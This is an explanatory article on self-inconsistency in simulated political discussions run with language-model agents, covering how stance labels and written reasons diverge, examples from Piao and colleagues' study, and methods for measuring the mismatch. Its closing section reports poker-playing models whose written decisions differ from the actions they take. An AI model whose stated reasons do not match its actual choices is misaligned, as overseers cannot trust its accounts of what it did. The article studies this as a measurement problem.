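# When a language-model agent's stated opinion does not match the reasons it writes

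## How is a language model given a political opinion?

In research on simulated political discussion, self-inconsistency is a mismatch between an artificial participant's recorded opinion and the text it writes. For instance, a participant listed as a Republican might write a message praising the Democrats. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* after encountering it in a simulation of a thousand artificial participants. The mismatch is possible because of how these simulations store opinions.

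A language model is a program that continues a text. It works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time: from everything written so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model computes again. The text supplied at the start is the prompt. The picking is usually random, which is what "sampling" means here, and a setting, the temperature, controls how random it is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

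*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*).

At temperature *T* = 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different opinions with no discussion in between. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. At *T* = 0.7, for example, a choice between two tokens at 80 and 20 percent becomes roughly 88 to 12, and as *T* approaches zero, the software picks the likelier token almost every time.

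In these simulations, an agent is a language model prompted to play one participant, together with a record of that participant's stance and messages. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program stores the record and includes it in the prompt at each step. A thousand agents are typically one model called repeatedly with different records. Saying that an agent "picks" an opinion means only that the model outputs one of the permitted labels.

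Social scientists built populations of agents long before language models existed. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, that societies show large-scale regularities, such as consensus or fragmentation, which arise from many local interactions. Modellers simulate these interactions to study how this happens. In a traditional agent-based model, each agent holds a number that represents its opinion, and an equation determines how that number changes when two agents meet. Modellers can use the equation to test a mechanism. For example, if they add confirmation bias, the agents tend to form clusters of opinion instead of agreeing. But such a model leaves out language and most of what distinguishes one person from another. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, give those two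 gaps as their reason for replacing the equation with a language model.

Simulated populations also have a practical appeal, because large experiments on real people are expensive, hard to organise and sometimes unethical. Piao and colleagues hope to use simulations to separate promising interventions from useless ones beforehand. Other researchers study the models themselves because companies now deploy them in large numbers. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn a model's individual preference, and that the effect depends nonlinearly on group size.

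In this literature, an "opinion" can be either a position on a scale or a text in which somebody sets out a view. The scale can be, for example, the survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which modellers code as −2 to +2. Starnini and colleagues remark that traditional models largely left out textual opinions. Simulations with language models often keep both, using the position for statistics and the text for conversation.

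### The simulation of Piao and colleagues

Each run concerns one issue, mainly party support, gun control or a ban on abortion. An agent's stated stance is one of five categories: left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right or right. On party support, these are worded as phrases that range from "strongly support the Democratic Party" through "do not have a tendency" to "strongly support the Republican Party". On gun control, "right" means support for weaker control, and on abortion it means support for a ban.

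The program first draws a stance for every agent from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with 40 percent of agents neutral. It also places the agents in a small-world network, where nearly all links join close neighbours and the rest reach further. Each agent starts with about four contacts. The agents receive no name, age, occupation or biography. At this point, the only political information an agent has is its stance, given as one of five phrases.

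The program uses the first prompt to turn the phrase into an argument. The prompt explains the five standpoints and instructs the model to assume it is someone who cares about the issue and to write a tweet of around 50 words "to persuade yourself" of the recorded stance. The program saves the tweet as the agent's supporting message.

To choose a partner, the model then reads its own agent's stance and supporting message beside those of another agent and answers whether it would enjoy continuing to share thoughts with that person. If the answer is no, the program assigns a random new partner. In response to a further prompt, the model states whether its agent wants to interact with or persuade the partner and, if so, writes a persuasive message, again of about 50 words. After two agents communicate, the program links them so that the sender can contact the same partner in the next round.

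In the last step, the opinion update, the model receives a prompt with the agent's previous stance, its previous reasons and the messages from its contacts. The model must decide whether the agent has been persuaded and choose again among the five categories. It must reply in JSON, a format of named fields that a program can read, with the category in a "tendency" field and a short explanation in a "reasons" field. The tendency becomes the agent's new stated stance and the reasons become its new supporting message. The cycle then starts again with the choice of partner.

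A model writes from left to right, so if it follows the requested order of the two fields, it outputs the category before the first word of the reasons. The written reasons therefore cannot have led to the category, and instead justify a choice the model has already written. The first supporting message comes from its own prompt, but every later one is the second half of a reply that begins with a new stance.

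Piao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with no worked examples in the prompt and 1,000 agents per network. They used 100 agents for experiments on individual traits such as confirmation bias, and 2,000 for one check. They also repeated the simulation at other temperatures and with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3. Most of the detailed figures come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations behind current models.

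A smaller version of the set-up has no network. Piao and colleagues give all the agents the same stance, have each generate a supporting message, and pair them at random. One agent in each pair sends one persuasive message, the other updates its opinion, and the run ends. Because both agents start with the same stance, a change of stance cannot come from meeting an opponent.

### Where the label goes and where the text goes

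The agent's record stores the stance and the supporting message in separate fields, and the program inserts them into prompts separately. The prompts in Piao and colleagues' supplement show which steps use each one.

| Step | Own stance in the prompt? | Own supporting message in the prompt? | What the prompt contains from other agents | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supporting message | Yes | Does not exist yet | Nothing | About 50 words of text |
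| Choice of partner | Yes | Yes | Partner's stance and supporting message | Yes or no, with an explanation |
| Persuasive message | No | Yes | Partner's supporting message and earlier messages | Yes or no, and about 50 words of text |
| Opinion update | Yes, the previous one | Yes, the previous one | Persuasive messages received | A new stance, then reasons |

In the basic version of the simulation, nothing forces an agent's stance label and its written reasons to agree. (A later version adds a self-check, a second prompt to check whether the output fits.) Suppose the program has labelled an agent moderate right, and the model writes 50 words in favour of the Democrats. The program saves both. When the agent has to persuade another agent, its prompt contains the pro-Democratic text but not the label, so the model will most likely write a second pro-Democratic text. The program sends that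 text to the other agent, which cannot see the sender's stance. At the first agent's next opinion update, its prompt describes it as a Republican supporter and, directly after that, gives reasons for supporting the Democrats.

The article is a little misleading on this point. In its main text, the persuasive message depends on both agents' opinions and reasons, but the prompt in the supplement includes only the reasons. A reader of the main text would expect the opinion label to correct a message that doesn't match it at this step, but the printed prompt has no label.

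Piao and colleagues compute their statistics from the opinion label that the model reports for each agent. They deliberately don't use an outside classifier to judge what the agent's text expresses, arguing that self-report is a standard and reliable way to measure political opinion in people. That's a reasonable argument for people, but agents in the simulation influence one another through text. When an agent's label and text disagree, the curves of opinion over time count it on the side of its label, even though the other agents read its arguments for the opposite side.

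### Other simulations with a stance and a text

The format is common. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) defines an opinion as a stance plus a reason. Its 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, or whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate. In each of ten turns, each agent read the opinions of five others, then completed a fixed sentence with one of five stances and a reason of at most 50 words. The stance again comes first, but the other agents see it next to the reason, so they would still know the stated stance if the reason argued for the wrong side.

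In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) asks each agent for a JSON object with exactly two fields, an opinion of 1 or −1 and a public message of at most 25 words. In one version of the experiment, neighbouring agents see both. The parser is strict about format, and one run dropped out of the analysis because a reply contained an extra field. But the parser would accept a correctly formatted reply in which the number means "agree" and the message argues against the statement.

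*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) samples an agent's opinion and its message separately. The model votes for or against a statement five times, and the average of the votes serves as the agent's opinion. Each vote is +1 or −1, so the average can be −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 or 1, but never zero. The program then has the model write a short message that states the majority position and gives one reason for it, even if the vote was three to two. El and colleagues repeat the vote so that the opinion depends less on chance, but they sample the message only once.

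Two other designs help to show what the format contributes. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts agents on a square grid, where each has a state of yes or no and answers a prompt that reports the states of its four neighbours. The program keeps only the yes or no, so no recorded argument can contradict it. Chuang and colleagues instead derive opinions from text after the start of the run. One agent writes a tweet, a second agent reads it and reports its reaction in words, and a separate language model converts that report into a number from −2 to +2. The number can differ from the report only if the classifier misreads it. A mismatch is still possible, because the persona in the prompt includes a starting belief and the classifier scores an agent's reports rather than the tweets it writes.

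### What counts as self-inconsistency

Piao and colleagues use the term for behaviour that deviates from an agent's assigned political persona, and they find it in all three kinds of output. An agent can argue for a stance other than its own in a supporting message, fail to argue for its own stance in a persuasive message, or update its opinion to a new stance that does not follow from the messages it received.

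"Assigned" is slightly too narrow a word, because the program assigns a stance only at the beginning and the model picks every later one. The definition has to cover a mismatch between the agent's stated stance, wherever it came from, and what the agent writes, as well as a mismatch between a new stance and the messages that supposedly caused it. A change of mind is not a fault by itself. The simulation exists to study changes such as an agent on the right moving left after reading several left-wing messages. But if the agent moves left after reading a friend's case for the right, the move has no visible cause in the conversation and falls under the definition.

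The similar-sounding term "self-consistency" refers to a decoding method that samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and keeps the answer that most of them reach. The five votes in the work of El and colleagues resemble this method. Self-consistency compares answers with other answers, so an agent could give the same stance in every sample and still write a message for the opposite side.

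Self-inconsistency is also different from lying, which requires a speaker to believe one thing and say another in order to mislead. Piao and colleagues mention deception separately, in a list of known misbehaviours of language models, and attribute self-inconsistency to the political bias of the underlying model. Their experiments compare a text with a label that may have been assigned at random when the run began. They don't test whether the model holds a belief that the text conceals.

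## What does the mismatch look like in the text?

The supplement of Piao and colleagues contains a table of twelve examples, four for each kind of output, all about party support. The researchers found the problem by following agents that had switched sides, so the examples show what the errors look like but not how common they are. Most of the examples involve agents on the right that praise the Democrats or move left, and none shows an agent on the left praising the Republicans.

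### Supporting messages for the other party

The clearest case is in the article's main text, where an agent with a neutral stance writes about equality, progress and inclusion, then adds "I strongly support the Democratic party". That statement matches the leftmost category on the five-point scale almost word for word. The agent's record therefore contains two different answers to the same question, and readers can see the conflict without interpreting the message.

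A second neutral agent is a harder case. It writes that staying informed about politics is important and that the Democrats "align more closely with my values". The message shows a mild preference, and many people who call themselves independent would admit to a similar one. Piao and colleagues merge the independents in an American election survey into a single neutral camp when they compare their simulation with real opinion.

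One agent on the right praises the Democrats for "inclusive policies", social welfare and "progressive values". Changing the party's name would not make the message match the agent's stance, because the reasons would still sound like a Democrat's.

The moderate-right agent, by contrast, cites the values its stance suggests and gets only the party name wrong. It writes that the Democrats' policies on "economic growth, national security, and individual liberties align more with my values". This would be an ordinary message from a moderate Republican if "Democrats" were replaced with "Republicans".

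Two readers could therefore classify the message differently. One who looks for the party the agent supports will answer "the Democrats" and report a contradiction, while one who ignores the party name and judges the values will probably answer "moderate right" and report no problem. Piao and colleagues define the stances on this issue by party, so the message is an error on their scale. It is nearly right for a researcher who only wants agents that argue like moderate conservatives. But the values are weak evidence, since Democrats also campaign on growth and security, and a real moderate Democrat could have written the same sentence.

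Another agent on the right recalls a tweet about the Republicans' focus on growth, responsibility and security, then claims that the Democrats "have stronger policies in these areas". The model named both parties, compared them and picked the wrong one, so the wrong name isn't always a one-word slip. The mention of a tweet suggests that this text came from an opinion update. If so, the model had output the label "right" only a few words earlier.

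Party names can change how people read a political statement. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), ten coders judged 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party names attached at random. They more often judged a statement favourable to immigration when it carried the Greens' name, and hostile when it carried the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

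Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements to four language models and found that even the centrist names shifted the labels. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by about 14 percentage points in a cautious estimate. In the analysis they used to compare the models with human coders, the increase was about 46 points for the models and 22 for the humans. Many of the statements were vague ("We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy"), so a name could easily sway the judgement. In the moderate-right agent's message, the name is also what the agent endorses, so a language model reading the message will very probably judge it by the name.

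### Persuasive messages for neutrality

In the persuasive messages, partisan agents argue for no party, and none endorses the other party. A moderate-left agent tells a moderate-left friend that the greater good "transcends party lines". Another proposes to find common ground "by staying neutral". A moderate-right agent recommends "neutrality and objectivity" to a moderate-right friend.

Piao and colleagues count a message at this stage as an error if it cannot persuade the friend to adopt the sender's current opinion. A plea for neutrality can't persuade anyone to move to the moderate left, but the friend in each case already held that position and didn't need persuading. If people had written these messages, we'd read some of them as polite, since a party supporter can call for dialogue across party lines and still vote for the party. "By staying neutral" is harder to excuse, because the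 sender is recommending that both agents give up the stance they share.

The fourth message in this group seems out of place in a table of errors. A neutral agent writes to a neutral friend, acknowledges the friend's "support for the values of the Democrats", and argues for neutrality, which fits the sender's stance. The message might still count as an error if the test is whether it is persuasive enough, but the mismatch is more likely on the friend's side. The sender sees the friend's texts but not its stance, and was evidently responding to something pro-Democratic that the friend wrote despite being recorded as neutral.

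The moderate-right sender's message also gives some idea of what its friend wrote. The sender agrees with the friend's belief in "staying informed and engaged in politics". If that is a fair summary of the friend's supporting message, the message gave no reason to support or oppose the Republicans, and an agent with any of the five stances could have written it.

### Changes of stance that the messages do not explain

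In all four published updates, the agent starts on the right and has received one message, which argues for the Conservatives. The models write "Conservatives" and "Liberals" here instead of the party names. Two agents become neutral, one becomes moderate left and one moves all the way to the left.

The agent that moves furthest has read a friend's appeal to economic growth, personal responsibility and individual freedom. It then explains that the Liberals "better align with my values" and lists the same three values in the same order. It also repeats the friend's promise of a stronger future, but credits it to the other side. As with the moderate-right agent, the argument is the same but the party named is different. This time the stance label also changed, to "left", which fits reasons that favour the Liberals, so a reader who compared only the stance and the reasons would find them consistent.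 To see the fault, the reader would have to compare the reasons with the friend's message.

The error is more obvious in a moderate-right agent that becomes neutral and gives a false reason for the change. It writes that "the tweet from my friend has made me consider" the benefits of supporting the Liberals, but the friend's tweet makes no case for the Liberals and asks the agent to support the Conservatives.

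The other two updates are easier to defend. In one, an agent on the right receives a courteous argument for limited government and free markets. It writes that it appreciates the respectful tone, and that it is moving to neutral because it also sees "the need for diverse perspectives". People do sometimes soften their views after a friendly conversation, but it's strange for an agent on the right to move towards neutral in response to a polite conservative argument.

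The agent that moves to the moderate left may be correcting an older mistake. Its friend writes that it understands the agent's concerns about social welfare and equality, and argues that the Conservatives share them. The agent replies directly that the Liberals "strike a better balance". These are surprising concerns to attribute to an agent on the far right of the scale, so the friend was probably responding to the agent's previous supporting message. The table omits that message, although the model had it in its prompt. If the agent's text was already on the left while its label was still "right", the update made the two match again, and the error happened a step earlier.

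In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 controversial questions, with and without a list of short arguments for one answer. He sampled 50 responses per question and kept the majority view. Across all the set-ups, adding the arguments never increased the number of questions answered against them, and mostly increased the number answered in line with them. If this is the usual pattern, right-wing agents that move left on right-wing arguments go against it. The comparison isn't exact, because these models had no assigned stance and taking the majority of 50 responses hides occasional stray ones. A single update at temperature 1 could be a stray response.

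The message may also have had nothing to do with the change. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions, then asked them to reconsider without showing them anyone else's answer. On questions where the five had disagreed, 37 percent of the answers changed. The wording of the request also mattered. On a set of difficult science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8 percent of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7 percent. Piao and colleagues ask the agent in their update prompt whether it has been persuaded, which could have a similar effect. Hao and colleagues can sort changes into corrections and new mistakes when a question has a correct answer. That isn't possible for party support, where a reader can only judge whether the new stance follows from what the agent read.

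Agents' changes of opinion can also be compared with people's. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a test that gives the same information to human participants and to personas played by language models, then compares how their beliefs shift. All five frontier models failed, mostly on content tied to the persona's identity, and the article concludes that the personas followed the model's stereotype instead of the information. Unsupported changes of mind are therefore not limited to GPT-3.5. The direction may differ, however, because a persona that follows a stereotype moves towards it, whereas the right-wing agents moved away from their stance.

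### Where people draw the line

The examples fall into four kinds, and each has its own excuse.

| Kind of mismatch | What a reader has to compare | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite stance | Stance and text | An agent on the right praises the Democrats' progressive values | Hardly any, unless the values fit the stance and only the name is wrong |
| Weaker or neutral stance | Stance and text | A moderate-left agent recommends staying neutral | Politeness towards a friend who already agrees |
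| Reasons that do not bear on the stance | Stance and text | General remarks about staying informed | The text is too vague to contradict anything |
| Change of mind that the evidence does not support | Old stance, earlier reasons, messages received and new stance | An agent on the right reads a conservative message and moves left | The agent's earlier reasons already pointed that way |

A neutral agent that endorses a party has no opposite stance to take, but "strongly support" belongs with the clear contradictions all the same.

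In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) examined how well people agree on a similar classification of politicians' statements. They collected 698 pairs of short political statements, mainly from German and Swiss websites that help voters compare parties, and had at least five people label each pair as consistent, unrelated or inconsistent in one of three ways. A surface contradiction is clear from the wording alone, as when a speaker supports the yellow party and is against the yellow party. Recognizing a factual inconsistency takes some knowledge of the world, as with a promise of extensive social benefits together with lower taxes. In an indirect inconsistency, the statements imply opposite attitudes toward some value, as when a politician calls the family the foundation of society but wants parents to pay for daycare themselves.

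The annotators had to imagine that the same politician made both statements on the same day. Otherwise a contradiction might only be a change of view, which Sagimbayeva and colleagues don't regard as bad in itself. The same-day rule works well for supporting messages, because an agent's stance and its message are recorded at the same moment. It doesn't help with updates, because the agent has read something in between.

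On this scale, the neutral agent that "strongly" supports the Democrats is a surface contradiction. The moderate-right agent is one too, provided the reader has seen the five categories. A reader who hasn't would need to know that the two parties are rivals to see the mismatch, which would make it a factual inconsistency. The persuasive messages for neutrality are indirect inconsistencies at most, and a lenient annotator could call the one about party lines consistent.

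The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.53 with all five labels and 0.51 with the three kinds of inconsistency merged into one. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, following Krippendorff, describe anything below 0.67 as poor. The vote was tied on about 16 percent of the pairs, and for these Sagimbayeva and colleagues picked one of the leading labels at random. Because of a mistake in the survey, some annotators also saw the same pair more than once, and they sometimes changed their label. Most of these changes were from one kind of inconsistency to another, most often from factual to indirect. Individual annotators matched the majority considerably better on surface contradictions than on the other two kinds.

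Sagimbayeva and colleagues removed the names of real parties from the benchmark so that they wouldn't influence the annotators. In the agents' messages about party support, the name is often what creates the contradiction, so people would probably agree more readily about a Republican who endorses the Democrats than these scores suggest. That doesn't apply when a partisan argues for neutrality, because no party name makes the mismatch obvious.

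## How is the mismatch measured?

Researchers can look for self-inconsistency in the stance labels or in the text. The first method measures how far agents move from their stated stance when nothing in the conversation should have moved them. It takes little effort because the program already stores every label, and Piao and colleagues base their reported self-inconsistency rate on it. In the second method, a reader infers a stance from each message and compares it with the label. The two methods can give very different results for the same agents.

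### Changes of stance between agents that agree

The indirect measure uses the small experiment without a network, in which an agent receives a single message from a like-minded agent and then picks a stance again. Piao and colleagues run it for each of the five stances and record the stances the receivers pick. The results form a five-by-five table called a transition matrix. Its entry *P*(*k*, *k*′) is the probability that an agent with stance *k* reports stance *k*′ after the message, so each row adds up to 1.

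Since no receiver has met an opponent, Piao and colleagues assume that ideally nobody moves. The ideal matrix has 1 everywhere on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and the self-inconsistency rate is the distance of the observed matrix from it:

*s* = [ Σ_k Σ_k′ *P*(*k*, *k*′) × |*k* − *k*′| ] / 5,

where *k* and *k*′ run from −2 (left) to +2 (right). In words, the rate is the average number of steps that agents move on the scale, with the five starting stances counted equally.

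A score of zero means no agent moved. The maximum is 3.2, because agents at the two extremes can move at most four steps, moderates three and neutral agents two, and (4 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 3.2. Agents that picked a category at random would score 1.6, and agents that all became neutral would score 1.2. Although the score is called a rate, it is an average number of steps, so 0.18 doesn't mean that 18 percent of the agents were inconsistent.

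Two invented matrices show how much the single number leaves out. Agents stay where they are unless the table lists a move.

| Starting stance | First example | Steps added | Second example | Steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (left) | No moves | 0 | No moves | 0 |
| −1 (moderate left) | No moves | 0 | To −2 with probability 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 (neutral) | No moves | 0 | No moves | 0 |
| +1 (moderate right) | To 0 and to −1 with probability 0.1 each | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 | To +2 with probability 0.45 | 0.45 |
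| +2 (right) | To +1 with probability 0.2, to −2 with probability 0.1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 | No moves | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.9 | | 0.9 |

Both examples score 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. In the first, only agents on the right move, always towards the left and sometimes far enough to change sides. This resembles what Piao and colleagues saw, where right-leaning agents occasionally ended up on the left but left-leaning agents did not end up on the right. In the second example, moderate agents on both sides become more extreme and none change sides.

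The second example may contain no contradictory text. A moderate-right agent could read a good argument for the Republicans, report that it now strongly supports them, and give reasons that fit. People who agree also sometimes persuade one another to hold their shared view more strongly. Piao and colleagues treat a similar shift as a finding in their full simulation, where contact with more extreme agents of the same camp pushes agents further from neutral. They call this an echo chamber effect. But in the paired experiment, a step from moderate right to right raises the self-inconsistency rate.

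In the paired experiment, the friend's label is no more extreme than the receiver's. But the receiver sees only the friend's message, and a moderate agent's message can be as strongly worded as an extreme agent's.

A signed score would distinguish the two examples. If *k*′ − *k* replaces |*k* − *k*′| in the formula, the first example scores −0.18, a drift to the left, and the second scores zero. Opposite errors cancel out in the signed score, so it works best alongside the original. Piao and colleagues also plot the matrices, which are more informative than either score.

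The rate can also be too low, because it measures drift in the labels and the calculation doesn't include the messages. If every agent wrote in favour of the wrong party and every receiver kept its old label, the score would be zero. The neutral agent that wrote that it "strongly" supports the Democrats adds nothing to the score unless some receiver's label changes. Drift to the opposite side after a friendly message is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the fault lay in the sender's message, the receiver's earlier reasons or the receiver's new choice.

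A probability of 0.1 in the matrix could mean that every agent moves about one time in ten, or that one agent in ten moves every time because its supporting message is already on the wrong side. Researchers could distinguish these cases by running each agent's update 20 times with the same record instead of once, which would also show which supporting messages to read.

The number of pairs also affects how reliable the results are, especially the zeros. If a move had a true probability of 3 percent, a researcher who ran 100 pairs would still have about a 5 percent chance of never seeing it. The rate also weights all rows equally, so neutral agents account for only a fifth of it, even though they make up 40 percent of the population when the full simulation starts. It therefore doesn't predict how far the whole population will drift. Piao and colleagues mainly use the rate to judge their self-check,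 which lowers it, but a lower rate could mean fewer moves or just shorter ones.

### Reading the stance from the text

To measure the mismatch directly, a researcher removes the stance labels from the messages and shuffles the texts. A reader, either a person or a judge model, sees the issue, the five categories and one message, and chooses the category that the message expresses. The researcher then compares that choice with the original label.

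The reader shouldn't know the label, because it would influence the reading. In the experiments with Austrian manifestos, a party name alone changed how people and models classified the same sentence, and a note that the writer supports the Republicans would probably do the same. Another count in Piao and colleagues' supplement, the number of times the self-check makes an agent try again, has this weakness. The count does depend on the text, but after a supporting message, the self-check names the stance and asks whether the model can recognise it. A model can more easily say yes to that question about a vague message than find the stance without help.

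The reader also needs a way to mark a message as having no stance. Otherwise, general remarks about staying informed will probably be labeled "neutral" and look like a contradiction if their author is on the right. For party support, it would help to read each message twice, once as written and once with the party names replaced by "Party A" and "Party B". A message with conservative values and the wrong party name would look like a mismatch only in the first reading.

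A confusion table can show the comparison, with the stated stances in the rows and the reader's choices in the columns. The example below uses invented data for 100 messages, with the five stances merged into three camps.

| Stated stance | Read as left | Read as neutral | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Neutral | 6 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| Right | 8 | 4 | 28 | 40 |
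| Total | 52 | 19 | 29 | 100 |

The label and the reading agree on the 79 messages along the diagonal. Most of the other 21 read as further left than their label, a pattern that the overall mismatch rate of 21 percent does not show. The match rate also differs by row, at 95 percent for messages from the left and 70 percent for those from the right.

Some of the agreement would occur by chance. In this table, 40 percent of the labels and 52 percent of the reader's choices are "left". If the reader had chosen at random in the same proportions, the label and the reader's choice would both be "left" for 0.40 × 0.52, or 20.8 percent, of the messages. Adding the same product for neutral (3.8 percent) and right (11.6 percent) gives a chance agreement of 36.2 percent.

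Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the chance agreement, then

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

Here κ = (0.79 − 0.362) / (1 − 0.362) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one stance dominates. If 90 percent of the agents were on the left, a reader who answered "left" every time would agree with 90 percent of the labels but have a kappa of 0. With five ordered categories, plain kappa counts it as a complete miss when the reader answers "moderate right" for an agent labeled "right". A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is often more sensible.

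Overall agreement is hard to compare over time because the mix of stances changes during a simulation. In Piao and colleagues' original runs, the share of neutral agents fell from 40 percent to 22.5 percent on party support, 5.1 percent on the abortion ban and 0.4 percent (four of 1,000 agents) on gun control. If neutral agents write off-stance messages more often than other agents, as in the invented table, agreement will rise as they disappear, even though no group of agents has become more consistent. Comparing each stance's row separately avoids this problem, as does sampling the same number of messages for each stance.

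A mismatch in the table can be the agent's error or the reader's. Suppose that 3 percent of messages really do support another stance. A judge model catches 90 percent of these, but it also wrongly flags 8 percent of the sound messages. It will flag 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.08, or about 10.5 percent, of all messages, and about three quarters of the flagged messages will be fine. If people check a sample and estimate the judge's two error rates, the researcher can work back to the true figure:

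true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.105 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) ≈ 0.03.

The rarer the real mismatch is, the more a slightly careless reader distorts the result.

### Public messages and private opinions

It would help to know how well people's labels and texts match. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected both from 2,788 participants in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified."

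Each participant first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree", with no neutral option, and explained it in writing. Participants then chatted with each of the other three members of their group, one at a time, for four minutes. Before each chat, both people wrote a short public post. At the end, everyone gave a private opinion again.

Chuang and colleagues also built an agent to stand in for each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, first private opinion and first post. In the main version of the test, the agents continued the discussion from there using their own messages.

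Each person or agent picks a label from the list as their private opinion. The public posts have no labels, so a judge model, GPT-5 mini, assigns each post to one of the same six categories. Its prompt includes the statement and the post, and in one version the earlier conversation, but not the author's private opinion. This is the direct method described above, but Chuang and colleagues use it to follow opinions over time, not to count contradictions.

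To check how clear the stances were, two people independently labelled 400 messages written by participants and models. Their kappa for stance was 0.81. They also judged whether each message was a valid contribution to the topic, and agreed on 96.8 percent of the messages, with a kappa of 0.89. These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 71 percent, which is high because most messages were valid.

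The stance result is much better than the alpha of 0.53 that Sagimbayeva and colleagues obtained when they asked people whether two political statements contradicted each other. The comparison is rough because the texts and coefficients differ, but it suggests that asking people to label the stance of one message at a time, and having a program compare the labels, works better than asking them to spot contradictions.

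The judge model agreed with human labels about 90 percent of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because Chuang and colleagues adjusted the stance prompt to match human judgement on the same sample. As the calculation above shows, a judge that is wrong about one message in ten could easily obscure a mismatch that occurs in one message in thirty.

They also had a second judge, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, read the messages. The rank correlations between the two judges' stance labels ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. This shows that the judges put the messages in a similar order, but their labels could still differ. For example, the correlation could be very high even if one judge read nearly every message as one step more favourable than the other did.

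Chuang and colleagues measured the spread of opinions within each group, using the standard deviation, and how much it shrank during the discussion. The table gives the decrease for people and for three small models without extra training.

| | Decrease in spread, public posts | Decrease in spread, private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.326 | 0.579 |
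| Mistral-7B | 0.348 | 0.476 |

People's posts and private opinions converged by about the same small amount. All three models converged more than people, and more in their private labels than in their posts. A researcher who stored only the labels would therefore report a stronger consensus than one who read the posts. After Chuang and colleagues trained Llama on messages from human discussions, its convergence fell to 0.106 and 0.062, much closer to the human figures.

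The judge model doesn't seem to cause the gap. When people did the labelling for 20 groups as a check, the spread fell by 0.24 in the Llama agents' posts and by 0.33 in their final opinions, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the human participants.

But the gap changed with temperature in a separate test of Llama. At temperature 0, the posts converged by 0.30 and the private opinions by 0.33, while at temperature 1 the figures were 0.41 and 0.27. Timing may also explain part of the difference between posts and private opinions, since an agent writes its last post before its last chat and gives its final private opinion after it.

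These figures also describe groups. If two members of a group swapped positions, the spread wouldn't change, so the results don't measure the share of agents whose post contradicts their private opinion. They do show that labels and texts from the same simulation can produce different curves.

Piao and colleagues compare their agents' transition matrix with one in which nobody moves. The benchmark by Chuang and colleagues instead uses the matrix of its human participants, some of whom changed their minds. To score the agents, they square the difference in each cell, add up the squares and take the square root. They then divide by the square root of the sum of the squared cells in the human matrix. A score of zero means the two matrices are identical. The untrained Llama agents scored 0.79 for posts and 0.88 for private opinions. People kept to the ends of the scale more than the agents did.

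A human matrix based on these participants wouldn't suit the self-inconsistency rate, because they met strangers who often disagreed with them. Their results don't show how much two people who already agree should move. Measuring that would require running the paired experiment with people.

The two methods can give different results, as one of the published conversations shows. A participant at first certainly disagreed that news organisations do a good job of reporting on government leaders, and still disagreed at the end. The Llama agent in the participant's place wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at "certainly agree". On a measure of drift, this is the largest change the scale allows, but comparing the agent's last text with its last label would show no mismatch.

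### Mismatches created by the parser

A program that extracts a conclusion from free text can also create a mismatch. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, showed this with poker, where every decision ends in an action the software can record exactly.

Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em against one another. In some prompts, Wang asked the model to reason in words, write its decision on a separate line after the word "DECISION", and then give its action in JSON, which the game carried out. A mismatch here means that the written decision differs from the action. Wang used two programs to extract the written decision. One read the labelled line, and the other searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found.

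| Model | Mismatch, free text | Replies with a usable phrase | Mismatch, labelled line | Replies with a usable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | No usable figure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

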